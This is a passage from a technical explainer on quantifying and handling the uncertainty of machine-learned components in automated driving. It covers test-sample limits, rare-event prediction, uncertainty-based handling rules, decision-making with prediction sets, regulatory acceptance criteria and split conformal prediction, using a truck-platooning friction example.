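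Engineers can also use both, by adding the model's own output or the disagreement among an ensemble's models to the factors in the tree. They then calculate the bound from the leaf counts. Jöckel and colleagues did something similar for a model that identifies blood cell types, and the wrapper's estimates improved when it took the model's answer into account.

Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021, including under poor conditions such as a shortage of training data. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries*, they concluded that wrappers were especially useful in those conditions. Both researchers also develop wrappers, and their benchmark is now five years old. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) is a broader comparison that adds conformal prediction, a method for computing prediction sets with guaranteed coverage.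 Wrappers gave the most reliable uncertainties for single outputs, which conformal prediction is not designed to provide. Combining the two methods worked best for prediction sets.

### How small a probability can data establish?

The most favourable result of any test is that no errors occur. If the true error probability is $\alpha$, then $n$ independent cases are all free of errors with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. To conclude that the error probability is below $\alpha$, engineers need so many cases that this probability is at most $\delta$:

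$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The inequality changes direction because $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is negative. For small $\alpha$, $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is close to $-\alpha$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so at 95 per cent confidence $n$ is about $3/\alpha$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error probability to establish | Error-free cases at 95% confidence | Error-free cases at 99.9% confidence |
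|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | about 690,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 300 million | about 690 million |

These are minimum numbers. A single error raises the requirement for 10⁻⁵ at 95 per cent confidence from 300,000 cases to about 474,000. A model must also be considerably better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true error probability of 10⁻⁵ has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 cases without an error, compared with 74 per cent for a model with a true error probability of 10⁻⁶.

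The cases also have to be independent, and this can reduce a large data set to a small one. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested detectors that find cars in laser scans, to show that on average at most 1 per cent of the accepted detections in a scan are wrong. The validation part of nuScenes, a public data set, has 6,019 annotated scans, but they come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Successive scans show the same cars from nearly the same place, so Patel and Jung argue that each recording should count as one case. That leaves 150 cases, and they need at least 299. Of their 240 tests, 168 gave a definite result when they counted scans, but only 5 did when they counted recordings.

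The same objection applies to published wrappers. The calibration images for the traffic-sign wrapper came from 392 filmed approaches to a sign, each copied 28 times with different simulated weather. The wrapper's lowest uncertainty estimate, after combining successive images, is 0.72 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. If only the approaches counted as independent, the bound at that confidence could not be below 1.7 per cent, even with no errors in all 392. The simulated weather adds some information, but much less than the same number of independent images would. In the blood-cell study by Jöckel and colleagues, 2.3 million calibration cells came from 33 blood samples.

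For the truck, suppose engineers can treat one friction estimate per minute of driving as independent. Establishing an error probability of 10⁻⁵ then takes 5,000 hours of driving without an error, and 10⁻⁶ takes 50,000. Each leaf needs its own evidence. If rain at night makes up 1 per cent of the driving, establishing 10⁻⁵ for that leaf takes 500,000 hours of driving overall, unless the engineers deliberately record more rainy nights.

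### Rare events on the motorway

Some safety requirements are stricter than any of the bounds above. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) consider a vehicle that predicts the paths of other cars over ten seconds and plans its own path around them. If its safety guarantee fails once in 1,000 such periods, a dangerous situation arises about every three hours. From US traffic statistics, they estimate that human drivers have a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ per period, and they argue that automated vehicles need 10⁻⁸ or less. The lowest probability they found in earlier work with explicit guarantees was 10⁻³.

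One study tested common uncertainty models on highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. Each model received the first two seconds of a car's path and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. It then drew a tube around the predicted path, sized so that the car would leave it only with a chosen probability. The study compared this probability with how often cars left the tube.

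The task was deliberately easier than real traffic. The models were given the lane each car was heading for, and the training data contained close matches for every test case. Only departures within a two-second window counted, because a real vehicle would replan by the end of it.

Even so, models that assume a normal distribution were accurate only down to a probability of about 1 per cent. Below that, the learned models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two to four normal distributions did no better. The normal model's tube for a probability of roughly 10⁻⁷ also reached into the neighbouring lanes, leaving other cars little room to drive alongside.

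Another method assumes no particular distribution and draws the smallest tube that contains the required share of the recorded paths. It was much more accurate than the normal model for probabilities above 10 per cent but failed not far below that, because hardly any recorded paths lie outside a tube for a rare event.

The lowest probability this method could handle was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues extended this trend to 10⁻⁸ and estimated that it would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the measurements, but the inverse proportion agrees with the rule of three and with a theoretical minimum for learning methods in general. The rule of three alone would require only about 90 million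 km (300 million periods of ten seconds at 30 m/s). Part of the difference is that learning where to draw a tube takes more data than confirming an existing one.

### Small numbers from an assumed distribution

A few hundred cases are plenty for engineers to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The formula then gives a probability for any deviation, even one far outside the data, so they can calculate a probability as small as 10⁻⁸.

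Suppose the friction errors in 200 calibration cases have a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are normally distributed and the estimate is 0.80, the probability that the true friction is above 1.0 is about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that in one case out of 1,000, dirt on the sensor raises the standard deviation to 0.16. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.0400 to 0.0403, and there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 200 cases had a dirty sensor. But the probability of a friction above 1.0 is now about 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times the probability calculated from the normal distribution.

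Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial data. They fitted a normal distribution to 10,000 points and checked it on 10 million new ones. The fit worked well on normally distributed data, but when they added uneven noise, rare deviations occurred about ten times as often as the fit predicted. More training data did not help, because the assumed distribution had the wrong shape.

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) assumes that a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution and computes an upper bound on its error rate from their mean and spread. The paper defends such assumptions on practical grounds, since testing a complete black box can take an infeasible number of cases. In its example, which distinguishes malignant from benign breast tumours, the scores passed a statistical test for normality in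 the malignant cases but failed it in the benign ones. Even a pass is weak evidence for estimates of very small error probabilities, because nearly all the tested scores lie near the middle of the distribution rather than in its tails.

### Ways around the limit

Cheng and colleagues consider prior knowledge the most promising approach. Engineers could specify rules that road users must follow, for example that a driver does not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then accelerate into it. A learned model would predict ordinary behaviour, and the rules would exclude the dangerous exceptions. They acknowledge that this replaces one challenge with another, because someone must specify rules that drivers will surely obey. The upper limit of 1.1 for the leader's friction is the same kind of prior knowledge, and it requires no statistics about the friction model.

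Redundancy can also reduce the amount of test data needed. If two components fail independently and each has an error probability of 10⁻³, both fail at once with a probability of 10⁻⁶. About 3,000 error-free cases for each component are then enough, instead of 3 million for the pair. But suppose that spray from the road blinds the sensors of both components in one case out of 10,000. The joint failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, and a test of 3,000 cases has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such spray. Engineers who don't want to assume independence have to test the two components together, which again takes 3 million cases.

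Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images of the same sign gave highly overconfident results for the traffic-sign wrapper, because the same rain or dirt affected all the images and their errors were therefore not independent. Cheng and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for sensors in some cases, but not for predictions of human behaviour. If a driver swerves without warning, all the predictors are likely to be wrong at the same time.

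Designers can also tolerate more error from the model. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) breaks down a system's safety targets into numerical requirements for its components, which can be much less strict. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021) assumes that developers must expect a low but not negligible error probability, and adds a supervisor to deal with the network's faults. In the stop-sign example by Kläs and colleagues, a missed sign violates the target only if the component also fails to warn that its output may be wrong. Other parts of the vehicle, such as a second source of information, reduce the danger further, so a target of 0.2 per cent can be enough.

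The rarity of full braking also relaxes the requirement on the truck's friction model. If the leader again brakes fully in one case in 1,000, independently of the friction error, an error probability of 10⁻³ keeps the collision probability at or below 10⁻⁶. About 3,000 independent error-free cases can establish that error probability. But the frequency of full braking also needs evidence, and its independence from the friction error is doubtful, because drivers may brake hard more often in rain and fog, where the friction estimates are also likely to be worse.

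## Should the controller receive a number, a distribution or a set?

An upper bound on the probability of error is a single number for a single value, for example 0.5 per cent for a friction of 0.97. The software around the model could instead deliver a probability distribution over all possible friction values, or a prediction set such as "0.97 or less". The choice affects how long a gap the truck has to keep. It also limits which goals the controller can have, because some require the whole distribution and others only a set.

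### Four handling rules

Groß and colleagues compare four handling rules, which differ in the form of the uncertainty estimate and in whether the acceptable uncertainty depends on the situation:

| | Fixed threshold | Threshold depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One value with one uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| A curve with the uncertainty of every value | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

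The uncertainty supervisor replaces a value with the fallback value if the value's uncertainty is above the threshold. The safety margin selector receives a curve that gives, for every friction value, the probability that the true friction is higher. This probability falls to zero at the upper limit of 1.1. The selector picks the lowest value whose uncertainty is acceptable.

If the true friction follows a normal distribution around the estimate $\hat\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, this value is

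$$x = \hat\mu + z\,\sigma$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the acceptable uncertainty: 4.26 for 10⁻⁵ and 4.75 for 10⁻⁶. For an estimate of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the selector passes on 0.971 at 10⁻⁵, and the truck keeps a gap of about 15.0 m. At 10⁻⁶, the value is 0.990 and the gap is about 15.4 m.

The supervisor cannot adjust a value. It can only accept or replace it, so engineers have to add a fixed safety margin to the model's estimate beforehand. Suppose they choose a margin of 0.18, so that the supervisor receives 0.98 whenever the model estimates 0.80. With an acceptable uncertainty of 10⁻⁵, the two rules lead to these gaps:

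| Standard deviation of the estimate | Supervisor: value and gap | Selector: value and gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98, 15.2 m | 0.885, 13.0 m |
| 0.04 | 0.98, 15.2 m | 0.971, 15.0 m |
| 0.05 | 1.10, 17.5 m | 1.013, 15.9 m |

The margin is nine standard deviations for the most precise estimate, far more than the truck needs. It is only 3.6 for the least precise, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.016 per cent, so the supervisor discards that estimate. The selector adjusts the margin to the precision of each estimate.

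The adaptive rules take another input that changes the threshold. Groß and colleagues mention low speed, which would make a rear-end collision less severe, and they also accept more uncertainty while a human driver supervises the truck. If the driver looks away and the threshold drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the selector lengthens the gap from 15.0 to 15.4 m (with a standard deviation of 0.04). The supervisor lengthens it from 15.2 to 17.5 m, because the uncertainty of 0.98 is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which now exceeds the threshold.

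The result is similar when several inputs are uncertain and engineers give each a share of the acceptable uncertainty. If friction's share is a quarter of 10⁻⁵, the selector's gap grows to 15.3 m, while the supervisor again uses the fallback value. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adopts the four rules for aircraft and calls them all "value overriding". It chooses among them based on the form in which the uncertainty is given.

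### How much the extra information saves

Groß and colleagues simulated an established platoon of two trucks driving at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. They weighted the weather with 300 days of dry roads, 100 of light rain, 60 of snow and 5 of heavy or freezing rain, which add up to 465 days and so can only be relative weights. The expected friction ranges from 0.8 on dry asphalt to 0.14 on glaze, and the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.02 to 0.075. A driver supervises the truck half the time. The acceptable uncertainty is 10⁻⁵ with supervision and 10⁻⁶ without.

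| What the distance calculation uses | Mean gap, reaction time 0.1 s | Mean gap, reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction of 1.1 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with the same uncertainty in all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Single runtime value, fixed threshold | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Single runtime value, adaptive threshold | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Distribution, fixed threshold | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
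| Distribution, adaptive threshold | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

Replacing the single runtime value with a distribution shortens the gap by 2.0 m, more than any other step. The adaptive threshold shortens it by only about 0.3 m. A longer reaction time adds the same distance to every gap, so the total reduction is 4.3 m in both columns, but it falls from 29 to 13 per cent of the worst-case gap.

The benefit depends on how precise the estimates are. At a friction of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, neither the selector nor the supervisor did better than the worst case. The threshold hardly matters when the estimates are precise. In the safe-distance example, making the threshold ten times as strict lengthens the selector's gap by about 0.25 m if the standard deviation is 0.02, and by almost 0.5 m if it is 0.05.

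Groß and colleagues used no real friction model in the simulation, but drew the errors from normal distributions, cut off at 0.1 and 1.1. They gave the handling rules the exact standard deviation. If the software overlooks the dirty sensor that quadruples the standard deviation in one case out of 1,000, the true friction exceeds 0.971 with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the acceptable uncertainty.

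Engineers who do not want to assume a distribution can build the curve by counting, for each possible margin, how often the true friction was above the resulting value and computing an upper bound on that frequency. But 2,000 calibration cases without an error cannot establish an uncertainty below 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the selector would then always choose 1.1, and the truck would keep the worst-case gap. The saving of 4.3 m is therefore an estimate of what a very well-understood model could achieve.

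### Minimising the expected cost

The handling rules all limit how often the friction value is too low. A controller can also aim for the best result on average. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral, and they describe its preferences with a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Simeone writes the best action as

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s\mid o)}\,[\,u(s,a)\,]$$

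where $s$ is the unknown state (here the true friction), $o$ is the observation, $p(s\mid o)$ is the distribution of the state given the observation, and $u(s,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent needs nothing from the observation except this distribution, but in general it needs all of it.

Suppose every metre of gap costs 1 and a gap that is too short costs 10,000 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the expected cost is lowest at a gap of 14.9 m, which has a 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ probability of being too short. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the best gap is 13.0 m and the probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The costs are the same in both cases, but reducing the risk takes more metres when the distribution is wider, so the best gap leaves a higher risk. A controller that receives one friction value and one uncertainty cannot find either optimum.

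Nobody knows the true distribution, but calibrated forecasts are enough for a weaker kind of optimum. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) recall in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that if an agent's forecasts are calibrated, no rule that uses only those forecasts achieves a higher average utility than acting as if each forecast were true. For the truck, the forecasts would have to be calibrated down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁵, because the best gap lies at that level.

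### Value-at-risk and prediction sets

Safety requirements often limit the frequency of failures instead of the average cost. A controller can meet such a requirement by maximising the value-at-risk, the utility that an action reaches with at least a stated probability. For an action $a$ and an accepted failure probability $\alpha$, it is

$$V_\alpha(a) = \max\{\nu : P(u(s,a) \ge \nu) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

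Let the truck's utility be minus the gap in metres if the gap is long enough, and −1,000 if it is too short. A gap of 12 m is too short with a probability of 11 per cent, so at $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁵ its value-at-risk is −1,000. A gap of 16 m is almost always long enough and has a value-at-risk of −16. The best choice is 15.0 m, the same gap the safety margin selector produces.

The controller can find this gap without knowing the distribution. It only needs the prediction set "0.971 or less", which has a coverage of 1 − 10⁻⁵, and the max-min rule:

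$$a_{\text{mm}} = \arg\max_a \; \min_{s \in C} u(s,a)$$

For each action, the rule finds the lowest utility across the states in the set $C$, then picks the action whose lowest utility is highest. The worst friction in the set is 0.971, which requires a gap of at least 15.0 m. A longer gap would waste space, so the rule picks 15.0 m.

Simeone gives a short proof that coverage always yields such a guarantee. Let $C$ contain the true state with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and let $m$ be the worst-case utility of the max-min action within $C$. Every state in $C$ gives this action a utility of at least $m$. Whenever the true state lies in $C$, the utility is therefore at least $m$, so

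$$P(u(s,a_{\text{mm}}) \ge m) \;\ge\; P(s \in C) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The value-at-risk is the highest utility for which such an inequality holds, so it cannot be lower than $m$.

A controller can use a set without giving up any value-at-risk, even though a set contains less information than a distribution. Let $V$ be the highest value-at-risk that any action can achieve. The set consists of all states in which the action that achieves it has utility at least $V$. By the definition of value-at-risk, these states have a total probability of at least $1-\alpha$, so they form a valid prediction set. The action's worst-case utility within this set is at least $V$, so the max-min rule finds an action that is just as good. By the previous proof, no set with the same coverage can lead to a higher guaranteed value.

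The result applies only to a well-chosen set. If the truck requires only 95 per cent coverage, the set "0.866 or less" gives a gap of 12.5 m, and the symmetric range from 0.722 to 0.878 gives 12.8 m. Both sets provide that coverage, but half of the misses the symmetric range allows are friction values below 0.722, which pose no danger to a following truck.

The designer of the set therefore has to know how the controller will use it. The function that assesses the follower's own braking would need a second set with a lower limit on friction, whereas a single distribution would serve both functions.

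Kiyani and colleagues proved the equivalence for guarantees that hold on average over all inputs, the form that data can support without further assumptions. They also showed that if a controller knows only the set and its average coverage, the max-min rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, as long as $\alpha$ is below one half. Their optimal sets give more coverage to inputs for which raising it reduces utility less.

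An average guarantee can therefore hold even when one action is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle overtakes in 5 per cent of its decisions and stays in its lane in the rest. If overtaking fails in 15 per cent of cases and staying in lane fails in 0.2 per cent, the overall failure rate is 0.94 per cent. The vehicle meets a limit of 1 per cent even though about one in seven overtaking manoeuvres fails.

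*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. This is harder because the sets determine which action the vehicle takes, and the action determines which cases the sets have to cover. Sets that meet this stricter condition still give a safe rule, but it may not be the best one. For example, a vehicle may stay in its lane in some cases where overtaking would have been safe. On two real data sets, the method considerably reduced failures for individual actions while keeping utility competitive. It works for a finite list of actions, so it does not apply directly to a gap that can be any length.

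### How bad the failures are

The max-min rule ignores outcomes outside the prediction set. Suppose a set with 99.9 per cent coverage contains only "no pedestrian". With no pedestrian, driving on has a loss of 0 and braking has a loss of 1, so the vehicle drives on, however large the loss from a collision would be.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, adapt the rule for agents that minimise the expected cost but know only the set and its coverage. They assume the least favourable distribution that agrees with the coverage. It puts a probability of $1-\alpha$ on the most expensive outcome inside the set and, if something outside is worse, the remaining $\alpha$ on the most expensive outcome there. The expected cost of an action $a$ is then

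$$L(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,[\,\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\,]_+$$

where $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the highest costs inside and outside the set. If a collision costs 10,000, driving on has an expected cost of up to 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the vehicle should brake. With a coverage of 99.999 per cent, the expected cost of driving on is at most 0.1, and the vehicle can continue. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, the adapted rule led to fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially where outcomes outside the set were expensive.

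Their formula assumes that the coverage holds for every input, which is generally impossible to guarantee from data when inputs vary continuously. Wang and Dobriban use the rule with average coverage and justify this with their experimental results. For a rare situation such as rain at night, the true probability of an outcome outside the set could be much higher than $\alpha$, and the expected cost would rise in proportion.

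Value-at-risk has the same weakness, since it depends on how often failures occur and not on how severe they are. Two friction models might both be wrong in the dangerous direction once in 100,000 cases when the truck keeps a 15.0 m gap. With the first model, the true friction in these cases is 0.98, and if the leader brakes fully, the follower hits it at about 6 km/h. With the second, the true friction is 1.1 and the impact speed is about 20 km/h. If utility is minus the impact speed, both models give a value-at-risk of zero at $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁵.

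The conditional value-at-risk distinguishes between them. It is the average utility in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(s,a) \mid u(s,a) < V_\alpha(a)\,]$$

For full braking, the conditional value-at-risk is about −6 km/h with the first model and −20 km/h with the second. The formula assumes that the failures make up exactly the share $\alpha$, as they do here. The conditional value-at-risk approaches the ordinary average as $\alpha$ approaches 100 per cent and the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Simeone notes that it also equals the lowest average utility over a particular credal set, a set of distributions that the agent treats as possible.

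A controller that maximises conditional value-at-risk needs information about how large errors are when they occur, as well as a bound on their probability. An error-free test can support such a bound, but it gives engineers no errors to measure. They can assume the largest possible error, here a friction of 1.1, or assume a shape for the tail of the distribution.

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use conditional value-at-risk to train a driving policy for intersections without traffic lights. Their controller tightens its safety constraints gradually as uncertainty grows. They object to switching to a backup when uncertainty crosses a threshold, because a threshold chosen by hand may not suit other scenarios. In simulations, their controller balanced safety and efficiency better than the methods they compared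 it with. But the uncertainty estimate comes partly from disagreement within an ensemble, so a given degree of tightening does not correspond to a known probability of error.

### A threshold from costs

If engineers can state the costs of both kinds of mistake, the threshold follows. Suppose the probability that a pedestrian is on the road is $p$, needless braking costs 1 and a collision costs 10,000. Assume also that braking always prevents the collision. Driving on then has an expected cost of 10,000$p$. Braking has an expected cost of $1-p$, since it is needless only if nobody is there. Braking is cheaper if

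$$10{,}000\,p > 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{10{,}001} \approx 10^{-4}$$

The collision probability at which a vehicle should brake depends only on how bad a collision is relative to needless braking, so that ratio can be worked out from the threshold. Braking at any probability above 10⁻⁶ implies that a collision is about a million times as bad as needless braking, even if the vehicle's designers never discussed the ratio.

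The cost must be that of the event whose probability the model outputs. If the leader again brakes fully in one case out of 1,000, a friction estimate that is too low has an expected cost of 10 instead of 10,000. With a cost of 1 for using the fallback value, the truck should then accept the estimate up to an uncertainty of 1 in 11. That threshold seems far too lax because a cost of 1 is too high for the fallback. Keeping a few extra metres for a moment has a much lower cost than needless emergency braking. If the fallback's cost is 0.001, the threshold returns to about 10⁻⁴.

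The calculation also assumes that $p$ is the error probability itself, not an upper bound on it. With a bound of 2.3 per cent, like the one for rain at night, a vehicle with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ uses the fallback value every time. The true error probability may be so much lower that the costs don't justify this caution. Designers who compare a bound with a cost-based threshold are therefore choosing to treat a lack of data as if it were a high probability of error.

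### A threshold from an accepted rate of harm

Safety engineers usually start from a rate of harm that society accepts, which avoids putting a price on a collision. Kläs and colleagues name two principles for choosing this rate. Minimum endogenous mortality limits the additional risk from a technology to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group. A positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, to derive how much of the accepted rate a learned component may contribute. Existing standards apply such targets only to random faults, so applying them to a model's errors goes beyond those standards.

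ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component being broken, contains an example of such a derivation. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) restates it as

$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P_{E\mid HB}\cdot P_{C\mid E}\cdot P_{S\mid C}$$

- $A_H$ is the accepted rate of a certain harm, for instance deaths per hour.
- $R_{HB}$ is the permitted rate of the hazardous behaviour, such as keeping too short a gap.
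- $P_{E\mid HB}$ is the probability that the behaviour meets a situation in which it is dangerous.
- $P_{C\mid E}$ is the probability that nobody can then prevent the accident.
- $P_{S\mid C}$ is the probability that the accident is severe enough to cause the harm.

Suppose the accepted rate is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2 (invented values). Their product is 0.001, so the truck may keep too short a gap 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, about 30,000 hours of driving without such an event would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than this. Testing the death rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death.

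The three probabilities therefore reduce the required testing by a factor of 1,000, and a mistake in any of them changes the result proportionally. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* finds that the derivation uses conditional probabilities incorrectly. It also points out that exposure to a situation can depend strongly on the system's own decisions. For example, a truck that tends to drive in dense traffic will encounter vehicles braking hard ahead of it more often than accident statistics from human drivers suggest.

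### Who decides

The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value for market introduction. Manufacturers may use other measures if they show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

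The European Transport Safety Council objected to this provision when it was a draft. It acknowledged that approval authorities would assess the criteria, but argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. It also wanted the criteria to be stricter than current accident rates and to become stricter over time. The final regulation still leaves the definition to the manufacturer.

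According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. A March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle regulations, describes the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria. Under that approach, manufacturers have to justify many of the numbers themselves.

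A regulator could set the accepted rate of deaths without setting the threshold for a friction estimate. The rate measures how much risk the public has to bear. The threshold also depends on the vehicle's brakes, its other sensors and how often it uses the estimate, and the manufacturer knows these best.

### Dividing situations too finely

The same kind of calculation can give a threshold that depends on the situation. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses a risk norm, which sets a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity. Dividing the average time between dangerous encounters by this minimum gives the permitted probability of an accident per encounter. If pedestrians step in front of the vehicle once every 10 hours on average and the norm is 10 million hours, the vehicle may hit at most one in a million of them. The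 permitted probability is higher where such encounters are rarer. If the vehicle cannot meet the requirement, it has to drive more slowly.

Now suppose that engineers divide these encounters into ten equally common types, such as "at dusk, in rain, near a bus stop". Each type occurs once every 100 hours. If the engineers apply the norm of one accident per 10 million hours to each type separately, the permitted failure probability rises to one in 100,000. The vehicle is then allowed to cause an accident every million hours, which is ten times the original rate, although the roads and the vehicle are the same.

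ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, has the same problem with its safety levels. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, engineers rate each hazardous event by how often the situation occurs (up to 4 points), how severe the harm would be (up to 3) and how hard it would be to control (up to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A very frequent situation with the highest ratings for severity and difficulty of control therefore gets level D. If engineers split it into many rare situations with 2 points each for frequency and the other ratings stay the same, each gets level B.

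The standard forbids lowering the level inappropriately through an overly detailed list of situations, and Groß and colleagues apply this rule to adaptive thresholds. One safeguard is to set the total acceptable uncertainty first, then check that the sum of the thresholds, weighted by how often each situation occurs, doesn't exceed it. In the simulation by Groß and colleagues, the driver supervises half of the time, so the average acceptable uncertainty is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁶ if the stricter threshold always applied.

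The looser threshold leaves the risk of harm unchanged only if the supervising driver prevents nine out of ten of the accidents that would otherwise happen. This is doubtful when the controller's reaction time is 0.1 s, because a driver who needs 0.8 s to react travels 16 m at 20 m/s before braking, more than the entire 15.0 m gap. The driver could still help by noticing beforehand that the truck is following too closely for the road conditions, but the difference between 15.0 and 15.4 m is hard to see from a driver's seat.

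## How can a range be guaranteed to contain the true value?

The prediction set "0.971 or less" gave the truck a gap of 15.0 m, but its coverage depended on the friction errors following a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Engineers rarely know how a model's errors are distributed. Conformal prediction uses calibration data to build a set with guaranteed coverage, whatever the distribution and however poor the model. Other methods derive a range by making an assumption about the true relationship, such as that friction cannot change abruptly as a road gets wetter. In either case, the guarantee also applies to a controller that acts on the worst value in the range, as Simeone proved for prediction sets.

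### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple and widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a score that is higher the worse a prediction fits the true value. For the truck, only friction above the prediction is dangerous, so the score can be the true friction minus the predicted friction. With $n$ calibration cases and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, engineers take these steps:

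1. They train the friction model on separate data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. They compute the score of every calibration case.
3. They sort the scores and pick the one at position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the margin.
4. During operation, the software adds the margin to each prediction. The prediction set contains every friction value up to the sum.

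With 999 calibration cases and an error rate of 1 per cent, $k$ is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the margin is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.09 and the model predicts 0.80, the set is "0.89 or less" and the truck keeps a gap of 13.1 m.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. So are cases picked at random from a fixed collection without putting any back, although they are not independent.

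Suppose the new case's score joins the 999 calibration scores, and no two scores are equal. Because every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is no larger than the margin exactly when its rank is 990 or lower. With $\hat\mu$ for the predicted friction, $\mu$ for the true friction and $S_{(990)}$ for the margin, this gives

$$P\big(\mu \le \hat\mu + S_{(990)}\big) = \frac{990}{1000} = 99\%$$

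Ties between scores can only increase the coverage. Without ties, the coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$, so the set isn't much more conservative than necessary.

The $n+1$ in the formula accounts for the new case, which matters when data are scarce. With 50 calibration cases and a target error rate of 1 per cent, the largest score is the smallest margin that at most 1 per cent of those cases exceed. But a new case has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding all 50 scores, so the error rate would be about 2 per cent. The conformal rule requires the 51st smallest score, and because there are only 50, the margin is infinite.

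The proof holds for a model of any quality. A model that predicts 0.80 for every road gets the same coverage as a good one but needs a much larger margin. The choice of score also affects the width. If the software estimates a standard deviation for each prediction, engineers can divide each score by it. Suppose the 990th smallest scaled score is 2.4. A prediction of 0.80 with an estimated standard deviation of 0.02 then gets a margin of 0.048 and a gap of 12.0 m. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.05, the margin is 0.12 and the gap is 13.9 m. Poor estimates make the ranges wider than necessary, but the average coverage stays the same.

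Engineers can also use the same calibration data for the function that estimates the follower's own braking, where lower friction than predicted is dangerous. They compute a separate margin for each side of the prediction and allow half the total error rate on each. With 999 cases, each margin is the 995th smallest score in its direction.

The guarantee fails if engineers have already used the calibration data for something else. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of choosing between two models by their error on the calibration data. The chosen model's error may have been low partly by luck, in which case its errors on new data tend to be larger.

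### An average over calibration sets

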